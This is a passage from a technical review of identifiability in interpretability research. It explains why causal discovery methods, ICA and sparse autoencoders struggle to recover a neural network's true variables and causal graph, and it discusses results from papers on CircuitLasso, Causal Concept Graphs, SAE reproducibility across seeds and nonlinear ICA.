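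The class is guaranteed to contain the true graph if three assumptions hold and the independence tests give the right answers. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable is independent, given its parents, of every variable it does not influence directly or indirectly. Faithfulness means that the data contain no independences beyond those this condition implies. Causal sufficiency means that no two recorded variables share an unrecorded common cause. Yu and colleagues warn that an early mistake in the tests can cause many later ones. Accurate tests are easier to achieve in a network than in biology, because researchers can run the network on as many inputs as their compute allows.

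Causal sufficiency fails when a researcher records only part of a network. For example, two features in layer 5 may both depend on an attention head in layer 3 that was not recorded. The FCI algorithm (Fast Causal Inference) allows for such hidden causes. PC conditions only on neighbors, which can miss the separating variables when causes are hidden, so FCI searches more widely. In FCI's output graph, a double-headed arrow stands for a hidden common cause, and an open mark at the end of an edge means that the data do not determine whether an arrowhead belongs there. FCI assumes less than PC, so its graph is usually less specific, but it still assumes faithfulness, the assumption that causes the most trouble in networks.

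### Why deterministic activations break it

Real networks add no noise to S1, so step 4 goes wrong. Once x and y are known, S1 is a constant and cannot help predict S2. PC therefore treats S1 and S2 as independent given x and y, and deletes the edge between them. It has already deleted x–S2 and y–S2, so it returns x → S1 ← y with the output connected to nothing.

The smallest example of the problem is a chain X → Y → Z in which Y = f(X). Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023) work through it in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*. X fixes the value of Y, so Z is independent of Y given X. Z is also independent of X given Y, because X affects Z only through Y. PC deletes an edge when it finds such an independence, so it removes both X–Z and Y–Z. The graph does not imply the first independence, so the data violate faithfulness. Li, Dai and colleagues (2024)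 point out in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* that deterministic relations always violate faithfulness.

They also show this happening in US census records. Their five variables included a person's annual income and the same income multiplied by a constant adjustment factor. PC connected the two incomes only to each other, as if income had no relation to age, sex or occupation.

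A network's input determines every activation, so any two activations are independent conditional on the input. Leaving the input out of the measured variables may not avoid this, because a neuron's activation can differ on every input in the dataset. Its exact value then identifies the input and so determines all the other activations. Practical independence tests do not detect this because they fit a linear or smooth relationship and examine the residuals. Their results therefore depend on which relationships they can fit, much as the results in the previous section depended on which alignment maps the researcher allowed.

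Besides determinism, XOR-type connections and canceling paths can violate faithfulness, according to *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020). If the two inputs of an XOR network are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is independent of each input taken alone. PC therefore deletes every edge in its first round of tests and returns an empty graph, even though the network computes XOR perfectly. Canceling paths occur when one variable affects another both directly and through a third, and the two effects add up to zero. This could happen in a language model if a later component erased what an earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

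### Repairs for deterministic systems

Several fixes change which tests PC runs. One conditions only on certain variables, and others add tests to detect deterministic relations. According to Li and colleagues, none of these is guaranteed to identify the right class of graphs. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) mentions another approach, which is to remove all the deterministic variables first. In a neural network, this would leave only the input.

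Li and colleagues propose searching over whole graphs, using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra edges. An exhaustive search requires only a weaker assumption than faithfulness, namely that among the graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, those with the fewest edges all belong to the true graph's equivalence class. The addition example meets this assumption because the true graph has three edges, while a graph that bypasses S1 by connecting x and y directly to S2 needs four. The chain X → Y → Z with Y = f(X) violates it because the graph in which X points to both Y and Z also has two edges and fits the data equally well.

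Exhaustive search is too slow for large graphs, so their algorithm, DGES, applies it only to clusters of deterministically related variables and their neighbors. They prove that DGES finds the correct class for the edges outside the clusters and for those that connect a cluster to the rest, provided that every variable outside a cluster has fewer parents in it than the cluster's size minus one. The addition example meets this condition, because S2 has one parent in the three-variable cluster of x, y and S1. The chain does not, because Z has one parent in a cluster of two. The theorem does not cover edges within a cluster. If a researcher records a network's input and all its activations, every variable belongs to a cluster, so the theorem gives no guarantees.

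For linear models, Yang and colleagues derive conditions under which the whole structure can be recovered despite deterministic relations and hidden causes. They assume that every variable contains at least one independent source of variation that its direct cause does not. In a network, all the variation comes from the input. Once every neuron in one layer depends on every part of the input, neurons in later layers cannot contain a new source of variation, so the assumption fails.

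### Using the layer order

In a network, unlike in an ordinary dataset, the direction of any arrow between layers is also known, because later layers cannot influence earlier ones within a single pass. *Learning Directed Acyclic Graphs From Partial Orderings* (Shojaie and Chen, 2024) explains that graph discovery is much easier when the complete causal order is known, because it then only requires finding, for each variable, the earlier variables that help to predict it.

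Layer order is only a partial order, but this is enough if the variables within a layer do not affect one another. Neurons in the same layer meet this condition because the network computes them in parallel. The condition can fail if a researcher treats several layers as one block. Suppose X affects Y1 in a later block, and Y1 affects Y2 in that same block. A regression of Y2 on the earlier block alone will show a false direct arrow from X to Y2. Adding the other variables in Y2's block removes this arrow but can create new false ones, because some of those variables may be colliders.

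Knowing the order also does not always show which earlier variable is the parent. In an example from *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (Peters, 2014), A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, B is A plus a little noise, and X depends only on whether B is positive. Since A and B always have the same sign, the data fit A → B → X and X ← A → B equally well, even though every variable has its own noise. A network that copies a yes-or-no feature from one layer to the next would create the same ambiguity.

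Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) accept these limits to gain speed with CircuitLasso, the method they introduce in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. CircuitLasso runs the model once on each input, then uses linear regression to predict each component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the nonzero ones become the graph's edges. Yin and colleagues do not claim that the data identify the graph. They note that activations are deterministic, so the regression's residuals are linear approximation error, not random noise.

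Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on 17 tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. Its circuits differed from the true ones by 3.16 edges on average, compared with 2.98 for the best intervention-based method, and it took 16 seconds per task instead of 49. This is a good result for a method that doesn't intervene on the network. But when they applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 Small, it also linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". They consider this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts occur together in many sentences.

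### How many interventions are enough

An intervention can reveal causal structure that observation alone cannot. In the chain X → Y → Z, a researcher can set Y to random values independent of X. Z then varies with Y but not with X, which shows that the arrow into Z comes from Y.

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012) shows how many experiments are needed to determine a graph over N variables. It assumes that each experiment randomizes some of the variables and reveals all the resulting independences without error. If each experiment can randomize only one variable, N − 1 experiments are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. If an experiment can randomize any number of variables independently, about log₂(N) + 1 are sufficient. For 64 variables, that is 7 experiments instead of 63.

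Testing many pairs of variables at once reduces the number of experiments needed. To learn about the direction of an edge, an experiment has to randomize exactly one of its two ends. Randomizing half of the variables does this for every pair with one member in each half. The next experiment randomizes half of each half, and so on, until the experiments have covered every pair. If randomizing V1 has no effect on V2, there may be no edge, or the arrow may run from V2 to V1. A final round without any intervention distinguishes these cases by showing whether the two are connected at all.

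These numbers apply when there are no hidden causes or feedback loops and faithfulness holds in every experiment. In a network, activations that an experiment doesn't set are still deterministic functions of others, so more experiments may be needed. The most direct test is to change one activation while fixing all the others, which is how the first section defined a parent. Randomizing activations can also create combinations that the network never normally produces, and these may activate the dormant pathways described in the previous section.

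The larger limitation is that N counts variables somebody has already chosen. In the two-neuron network that computes "and", the hidden values h1 and h2 are the inputs x1 and x2 rotated by 20 degrees. Perfect experiments on these neurons would show that both inputs affect both neurons and that both neurons affect the output, which makes six arrows. This graph is correct, but it doesn't show that the network stores the two inputs separately. After the rotation is undone, each hidden variable has one parent and the graph has four arrows. More experiments on h1 and h2 would never reveal this simpler graph, because it uses different variables. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen similarly point out that a physical system described by differential equations has a high-level causal model only if suitable high-level variables can be defined, which they suspect may be the exception rather than the rule.

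### Learning the graph by gradient descent

Continuous-optimization methods replace the separate independence tests with a single fitting problem. They put the strength of every possible arrow in a matrix W, where the entry W_ij is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j. Gradient descent then looks for weights with which the variables predict one another well. The difficulty is to prevent cycles, since "this graph has no cycles" is a yes-or-no property and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. One solution is the penalty

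h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − M

where M is the number of variables and W∘W is the matrix with every entry squared. The matrix exponential adds up all the powers of W∘W, each divided by a factorial. The diagonal of the k-th power contains the total weight of all routes that return to their starting point after k arrows. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal, therefore equals M if there are no such routes and is larger if there are any. With two variables, an arrow of weight a in one direction and b in the other, h = 2·cosh(ab) − 2. This is zero only if a or b is zero.

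The penalty ensures that the result has no cycles, but not that its arrows point the right way. Deng, Bello and colleagues (2024), in *Markov Equivalence and Consistency in Differentiable Structure Learning*, note that such methods need strong assumptions to identify the true graph, and that the optimizer may exploit artifacts in the loss function. With squared error, for example, the direction of an arrow can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose two variables have variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.5. An arrow from the first to the second leaves a total error of 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4, while the reverse arrow leaves 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 4.75, so minimizing the error selects the first arrow. If we measure the second variable in units four times as large, its variance falls to 0.25 and the reverse arrow has the lower error. Deng and colleagues show that a carefully regularized likelihood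 can identify the sparsest model in the equivalence class.

### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, applied this approach to GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 24 layers. They averaged the activations at layer 12 over each prompt and trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, of which 13 are active on any prompt. They then kept the 64 most often active features and fitted a linear model with the acyclicity penalty above. They did this separately for three sets of reasoning questions, with 300 examples each. The resulting graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

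To evaluate the graphs, they introduced a Causal Fidelity Score, which divides the effect of setting a selected feature to zero by the effect of setting a random feature to zero. A score of 1 means the selected features have no more effect than random ones. Ratios above 10 count as 10. The table shows averages over five runs on each of the three datasets.

| Rule for selecting 20 features | Score |
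|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows in the learned graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance | 3.38 |
| Largest activations | 2.48 |
| Random choice | 1.03 |

The differences are large and statistically significant, but they are not evidence about GPT-2, because Meherab and colleagues set the features to zero only in the fitted linear model. In a linear model, the effect of removing a feature is its activation multiplied by its learned weights. The score therefore shows that features with many arrows in the fitted graph also have large effects there. Random features often have no outgoing arrows, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its cap. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the reported score is a lower bound, but these zero effects also mean that the score favors any method that selects features by their arrows.

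The baselines are weak too. The paper names its variance-rule baseline after ROME, a method that locates facts in a language model by corrupting the input and restoring activations one at a time, but the baseline does neither. The evaluation also reuses the examples from which the graphs were built.

A more basic problem is that all 64 features come from the same layer. The autoencoder computes them in parallel from the same activations, so none of them can cause another within the network. Arrows between them can at most summarize how earlier layers make them vary together. When Meherab and colleagues removed the acyclicity penalty, the score fell to 4.2. They take this as a sign that the penalty helps recover a plausible causal order, but features in a single layer have no such order.

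A better test would intervene on the language model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a graph of SAE features from several layers. The researchers divided the graph into connected components, set one component's features to zero while the model ran, and measured how its next-word predictions changed. For most of the concepts and relations they tested, only a few components had a significant effect. This shows that those components affect the model's output, but not that each arrow inside them is correct.

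### Graphs over groups of variables

High-level variables usually correspond to groups of neurons or directions, so discovering a high-level model requires finding causal arrows between groups. Climate scientists have the same problem when they ask whether temperatures across the Pacific affect air pressure across the Atlantic. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl et al., 2025) compares three ways to solve it.

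The component-wise approach runs causal discovery on all the individual measurements and then combines the arrows between groups. It needs many tests, and the arrows between two groups may point in opposite directions. It can also fail because of relationships inside a group, such as feedback or near-determinism, that are irrelevant to how the groups affect one another.

Aggregation first reduces each group to a single number, such as its average or its position along its main direction of variation. This makes the tests easier but can discard relevant information. If one group affects another only through its second-largest direction of variation, a method that keeps only the largest will find no connection. The same could happen in a network, because later layers may not use the directions with the most variance.

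Ninad and colleagues favor a vectorized approach, which treats each group as one variable and tests whether whole groups are independent. This works with almost any structure within a group, including deterministic relations, but conditional independence is hard to test with many dimensions. When aggregation is unavoidable, they suggest checking whether the independences among the aggregates are consistent with those among the full groups, and adjusting the aggregation to improve the match.

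A graph over groups is well defined only if the groups form a causal model, with each group computed from its parent groups and its own outside influences. Arbitrary groups may not meet this condition. For example, if one group contains attention heads from layers 2 and 6 and another contains a head from layer 4, there can be arrows in both directions between the groups, creating a cycle even though the network has none. Keeping each group within one layer avoids the cycle but doesn't remove the determinism. If X, Y and Z are three successive layers, X still determines Y, and PC still deletes both edges into Z. Ninad and colleagues also assume that the groups are given and causally meaningful. Climate scientists can use geography and decades of research to help decide which measurements belong together, but there is no comparable guide for grouping a network's neurons.

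## Finding variables with linear independent component analysis and sparse autoencoders

Someone has to choose the variables before causal discovery can begin. In the two-neuron "and" network, distributed alignment search found the rotated inputs using labels from a proposed algorithm. Independent component analysis (ICA) could find them from the activations alone if the two inputs vary independently. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead assume that only a few variables are active at a time. Both methods treat activations as linear mixtures of hidden variables. The next section covers nonlinear mixtures.

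### Unmixing independent sources

ICA starts from the model

h = As

where h is the vector of activations, s is a vector of hidden variables called sources, and A is a fixed but unknown mixing matrix. A researcher sees many values of h and has to work out both A and s. This is impossible without a further assumption, because any invertible matrix M gives another solution, with sources Ms and mixing matrix AM⁻¹. ICA assumes that the sources are statistically independent.

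The classical theorem is that the data determine the sources up to order, scale and sign if the sources are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and there are no more sources than dimensions. Solutions that differ only in these ways form the harmless kind of equivalence class described in the first section.

A small example shows how independence can identify the original variables. Suppose s1 and s2 are independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the network stores h1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and h2 = (s1 − s2)/√2, which is a rotation by 45 degrees combined with a change of sign. The stored values are uncorrelated, so correlations do not reveal the mixing, but the stored values are not independent. If s1 and s2 are equal, h1 is ±1.41 and h2 is 0. If they differ, h1 is 0 and h2 is ±1.41. So h1 determines whether h2 is zero. The only rotations that remove this dependence return s1 and s2,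 perhaps swapped or with their signs flipped.

Now let s1 and s2 be Gaussian with the same variance. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The stored values h1 and h2 are then independent Gaussians too, so we can't tell from any amount of data which pair is the original. If only one source is Gaussian, the original pair can still be identified, because mixing a Gaussian source with a non-Gaussian one makes the results dependent.

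The example also suggests how to search for the original variables. Excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is zero for a Gaussian. It is −2 for s1 and −1 for h1, so mixing has moved the values closer to a Gaussian. ICA reverses the mixing by looking for the directions along which the activations are least Gaussian. Rare features stand out in this search. A feature that is 1 on one word in a hundred and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

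Researchers check methods like this on simulated data, where they know the true sources. The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). It pairs each true source with one recovered source, choosing the pairing that gives the highest total, and averages the absolute correlations:

MCC = (1/n) · max over pairings π of Σ |corr(sᵢ, ŝ_π(i))|

A perfect recovery scores 1, regardless of the order and signs of the recovered sources. A middle-range score can be very weak evidence of recovery. In the example, a program that returned h1 and h2 unchanged would score 0.71, since each has that correlation with each source, and 0.71 is the lowest score that any rotation of two sources can get.

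### Why language models probably break the assumptions

Suppose one layer of the addition network carries only a linear mixture of the sum S1 = x + y and the third input z. If the inputs are independent, S1 and z are too, so ICA would return them, and a researcher would learn which numbers the network adds first without having proposed an order. But if the layer also carries x and y separately, ICA returns x, y and z, because S1 is a mixture of x and y. Variables in a causal model usually depend on one another because arrows connect them, and ICA cannot return a variable and its cause as two separate sources.

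Features of language are also dependent for more ordinary reasons. For example, the current word is much more likely to be "le" if the text is in French. ICA's limit on the number of sources is a second problem. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues list both problems as reasons why classical ICA may not suit neural activations. ICA returns components whether or not its assumptions hold, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the components are useful.

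### ICA on three language models

Early attempts to use ICA on language models found no gain in interpretability over SAEs. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, blame the software. Standard ICA programs often fail to settle on an answer for a language model's activations, partly because a few words produce activations far larger than the rest. Their procedure works on one layer at a time:

1. Collect a million activations from random positions in ordinary text, and scale each to length 1 so that outliers count no more than other words.
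2. Center the activations and whiten them, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance. Only a rotation then remains unknown.
3. Run FastICA, an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the rotation to make every coordinate less Gaussian.
4. Accept the result if every direction has stopped moving. If some have not, accept it when 95% have, and flag the others as unstable.
5. If that fails too, halve the number of components and start again.

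On GPT-2 Small, the strict stopping rule accepted 2 of the 12 layers without the scaling and 8 with it. The 95% rule raised this to 10. Linear ICA is attractive because it takes less computation than training SAEs. Each SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection, was trained on between 4 and 16 billion words or word pieces, and the whole collection took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

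Liu and Han also applied the method to Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They drew 50 components at random from each of the three models and tried to describe what activates them. They found a usable label for 142 of the 150, and had high confidence in 127. A second expert then wrote new prompts to test these 127 labels, and judged 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The tests are quite persuasive for individual components. For example, a component labeled "After" scored −22.4 on that word in "I went outside to play after I finished my homework" and −1.0 when the word was replaced with "when".

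Two standard benchmarks compare the ICA components with public SAEs. In sparse probing, a classifier recognizes a topic from a few features, and ICA was competitive. In targeted probe perturbation, the experimenter removes the features most tied to one topic and checks that classifiers for other topics still work. ICA did better after removing few features, and SAEs matched or beat it after removing many. The two methods also find partly different features. For most ICA components, the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary was only moderately similar, and for some it was barely similar.

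None of this shows that the components are independent sources in the theorem's sense. A direction is easy to label if it responds to one recurring pattern, and the search favors such directions. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text each component needs before it activates. Less Gaussian components tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. This is a drawback when looking for algorithms, because a variable such as "which name came first" depends on words far apart.

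### Sparsity in place of independence

SAEs drop both the independence assumption and the limit on the number of variables. An encoder turns the activation h into a long vector of feature values z, most of them zero, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec·z + b_dec

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and together these columns form the dictionary. Training minimizes

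‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the feature values so that few features are active. The popular TopK version has no penalty and keeps only the k largest feature values.

When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can have several descriptions, or codes. For example, three directions in a plane could point east, north and north-east. The point (1, 1) is then either one step east plus one step north, or 1.41 steps north-east. If up to two features may be active, the activation alone doesn't determine which code is right. Codes with at most k active features are unique if no two of them produce the same activation, which researchers in sparse coding call the spark condition.

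Checking this for a large dictionary is impractical, so a simpler guarantee uses coherence, μ, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. The code is unique if fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 features are active. This guarantee is too weak for dictionaries of the usual size. With 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must have a similarity of at least 0.033, so the guarantee covers at most 15 active features, while a typical SAE of this size uses 40. The code may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

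An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem for this case. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reconstruct a suitable dataset perfectly with k active features, they are the same up to order and scale. The dataset has to cover the possible combinations of features very thoroughly. The size given in the theorem is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k features from the dictionary. For 16 features with 3 active, this is 940,800 examples. For 4,096 features with 40 active, it exceeds 10¹⁹⁰. Fewer examples may be enough in practice. With 16 features in 8 dimensions, Song and colleagues used 50,000 examples, and TopK SAEs reached an MCC of 0.97 against the true dictionary. SAEs trained with the penalty reached 0.63. (For dictionaries,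 the MCC uses the cosine similarity between directions in place of the correlation.)

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tried a harder version, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. They gave the SAEs the correct feature count and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), although they still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

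Real features differ greatly in frequency. When Korznikov and colleagues included this variation, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. A rarely used mechanism is hard to find this way because missing it hardly affects the reconstruction error. Better reconstruction can even be a sign that an SAE is exploiting the overlap between features without learning the true ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found this in SAEs with a more flexible encoder, based on a procedure called matching pursuit.

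### Do two runs find the same features?

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, but researchers can train several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and compare the dictionaries they learn. If the activations determined the features and training found them, the dictionaries would match.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted a feature as shared between two SAEs if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When nine SAEs were compared, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. SAEs shared a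 larger fraction of their features when they were trained longer, and a smaller fraction when they had more features. Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so being interpretable doesn't show that a feature would be found again in a second run.

Song and colleagues report better agreement, with an average similarity of 0.80 between matched TopK features on language-model activations. This result could be consistent with the lower counts, since the average would be 0.79 if 60% of the features matched at 0.95 and the rest at 0.55.

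Researchers have reached different conclusions about which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK far better on synthetic data. However, the TopK SAEs in the synthetic test had the correct dictionary size and the correct k, which nobody knows for a real network.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which features fail to reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared, using a similarity threshold of 0.7 between decoder directions. The average was about 75%, but few features were close to it, since many reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of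 words and word pieces, against 0.44% for stable ones) and responded more often to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

The unstable features of one run nevertheless lay in much the same region of activation space as those of another. Each run seems to find different axes within a shared subspace, much as any rotation of two Gaussian sources fits equally well. This subspace covers roughly 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is far too many for a single variable in a small causal model. A researcher therefore can't avoid choosing axes by treating the whole subspace as one variable, even though an alignment map can assign several dimensions to one high-level variable.

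Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs, kept those that appeared most often, and used them to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, so favoring stable features need not make reconstruction much less accurate. However, features that every run finds can still be wrong if all the runs share the same bias.

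### Making the codes reproducible

Two SAEs with the same dictionary can still activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that some dictionaries always leave this ambiguity, and propose three changes to the TopK design.

The first change lets features take negative values. A standard SAE often spends two directions on one concept, one for each sign, and such pairs have the highest possible coherence. The second adds a penalty that pushes the dictionary D toward an approximate isometry, meaning that codes and their reconstructions have nearly the same length:

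(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This helps because if two codes z and z′ give the same reconstruction, then D(z − z′) = 0, and the left-hand inequality implies z = z′ when δ is below 1. The classical version requires the condition to hold for every combination of features, but Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations formed by joining the active features of two inputs from the data. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct well, and the data are varied enough, their dictionaries and codes nearly agree up to order and sign. In particular, no two features may always occur together.

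The third change replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the code in five steps, because a single step often can't find the best sparse code. The table adds the changes one at a time. "Overlap" is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Design | Overlap, synthetic data | Overlap, Pythia 160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Reconstruction error, Pythia |
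|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| Negative values allowed | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| With isometry penalty | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

The full method is almost perfectly reproducible on synthetic data. The comparison with ordinary TopK favors it somewhat, because the synthetic features take both signs and TopK cannot represent a negative value with one direction. On Pythia's activations, no design beats TopK on both overlap and reconstruction error. The five-step encoder has the lowest error but also the least overlap. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. They found the same trade-off on DINOv2, an image model. At the best overlap on Pythia, 0.631, more than a third of the features active in either run were not active in both.

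### What each design can see

Comparing seeds cannot reveal a bias that every run shares. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that the encoder's design creates such biases by limiting the regions of activation space where a feature can be active. In a ReLU SAE, the original design, and in JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each feature, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Both therefore assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. TopK features compete with one another, which allows more flexible regions, but it assumes that concepts differ in angle and that each needs the same number of features.

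Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. One cluster lay close to the origin with others beyond it, so no flat boundary could isolate it. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on all of a concept's examples and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features reached 1 on a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never more than 0.5 on the cluster near the origin. In a second test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, so no small k worked for every cluster.

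This is likely to matter in language models. Earlier research found that some of them represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which requires two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE that activates features according to the input's distance from learned reference points, and it handled both artificial tests. SpaDE makes an assumption too, that distance separates the concepts, and they do not present it as the best choice for every network. A researcher who relies on one design will find the concepts that fit its assumptions and get no indication that there are others.

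The size of the dictionary also affects which variables appear. Barez and colleagues describe how a single feature for "bank" in a small SAE can split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Specific features can also activate in place of general ones. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. A high-level model that used the general feature as its variable "starts with S" would be wrong on such words.

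### Variables without a model

ICA and SAEs supply candidate variables and a direction for each, but not the causal arrows between them or the mechanisms. The arrows have to run between layers, and finding them takes further work, such as the search for circuits of SAE features described in a later section. Building a high-level model also requires reducing thousands of features to a handful of variables.

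The network also may not use these variables. A dictionary can reconstruct the activations even if some of the features it describes have no influence on the output. Barez and colleagues recommend testing each feature by intervention. Removing a feature should remove the concept it represents from the model's behavior, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither should change much else.

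However, passing an intervention benchmark does not show that an SAE has learned the network's own variables. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with some parts frozen at random values, or with dictionary directions kept close to a random starting point. On a causal-editing test, which checks whether changing features alters one fact without altering others, these restricted SAEs scored 0.73 and fully trained ones scored 0.72. Their interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 and 0.90. The loosest restriction still leaves room for learning, since a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature unrelated to that start. But if the fully trained SAEs had captured the variables the network computes with, they should have clearly beaten the restricted ones on causal editing.

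## Nonlinear independent component analysis and what next-token training identifies

Linear ICA finds only variables that a network stores along straight directions. Nonlinear ICA drops this restriction by replacing the mixing matrix with a function:

x = f(s)

Here x is the vector of measured values, such as a layer's activations, s is the vector of independent sources, and f is any smooth, invertible function. The measurements alone can't determine the sources, but they can when combined with information about what makes the sources vary. Related theorems about language models show that next-token training determines part of a model's representation up to a linear map. Both kinds of theorem concern the variables behind the data, and a network may compute with different variables.

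### Why independence is not enough

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998), in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, and in a journal paper the following year, showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if f is unrestricted. Their proof generalizes a construction that Darmois published in the early 1950s. As *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains, it starts from any two measured variables and defines a new one:

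g(ξ1, ξ2) = P(x2 < ξ2 | x1 = ξ1)

This is the rank of x2 among all cases with the same x1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranks are spread evenly over that scale whatever x1 is, so the new variable is independent of x1. Together with x1, it still determines x2.

The addition network shows why this is a problem. Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and take their sum S1 as the first component. If S1 is 0.8, x is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.8. We can define the rank of x as the fraction of this range below it, so x = 0.2 has rank 0.25. If S1 is 1.2, x must lie between 0.2 and 1, so x = 0.4 has rank 0.25. The rank is uniform between 0 and 1 for every value of S1, so S1 and the rank are independent of each other, and together they contain the same information as x and y. We could also have started from x − y or almost any other smooth function of the two inputs.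 Linear ICA avoids this ambiguity because it cannot compute the rank, which is a nonlinear function of x and y.

With more variables, Hyvärinen and Pajunen repeat the step, ranking each new variable among the cases that agree on all the components found so far. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) outlines the proof and shows how one solution leads to infinitely many others. The components fill a cube evenly, and any map that rearranges the cube without changing volumes keeps them evenly spread. In two dimensions, for example, we can rotate each point of the square around the center by an angle that shrinks to zero toward the edges. The two new coordinates are still independent, but each depends on both of the old ones. Assuming non-Gaussian sources does not rule out these other solutions, because we can give each coordinate any distribution by stretching it separately.

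*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a parallel result for disentanglement, which aims for representations in which changing one underlying factor changes only one coordinate. The paper shows that any set of independent factors has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new factor depends on every old one. A method given only the data therefore cannot determine which set produced it.

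Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without access to the true factors. They leave open the possibility of disentanglement, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but the method has to make correct assumptions about that structure.

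### Adding a variable that changes the sources

Restricting f can make the sources identifiable. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves this for conformal maps, which preserve angles. Conformality is hard to justify for activations, because there is no obvious reason a trained network would preserve angles between the variables it stores.

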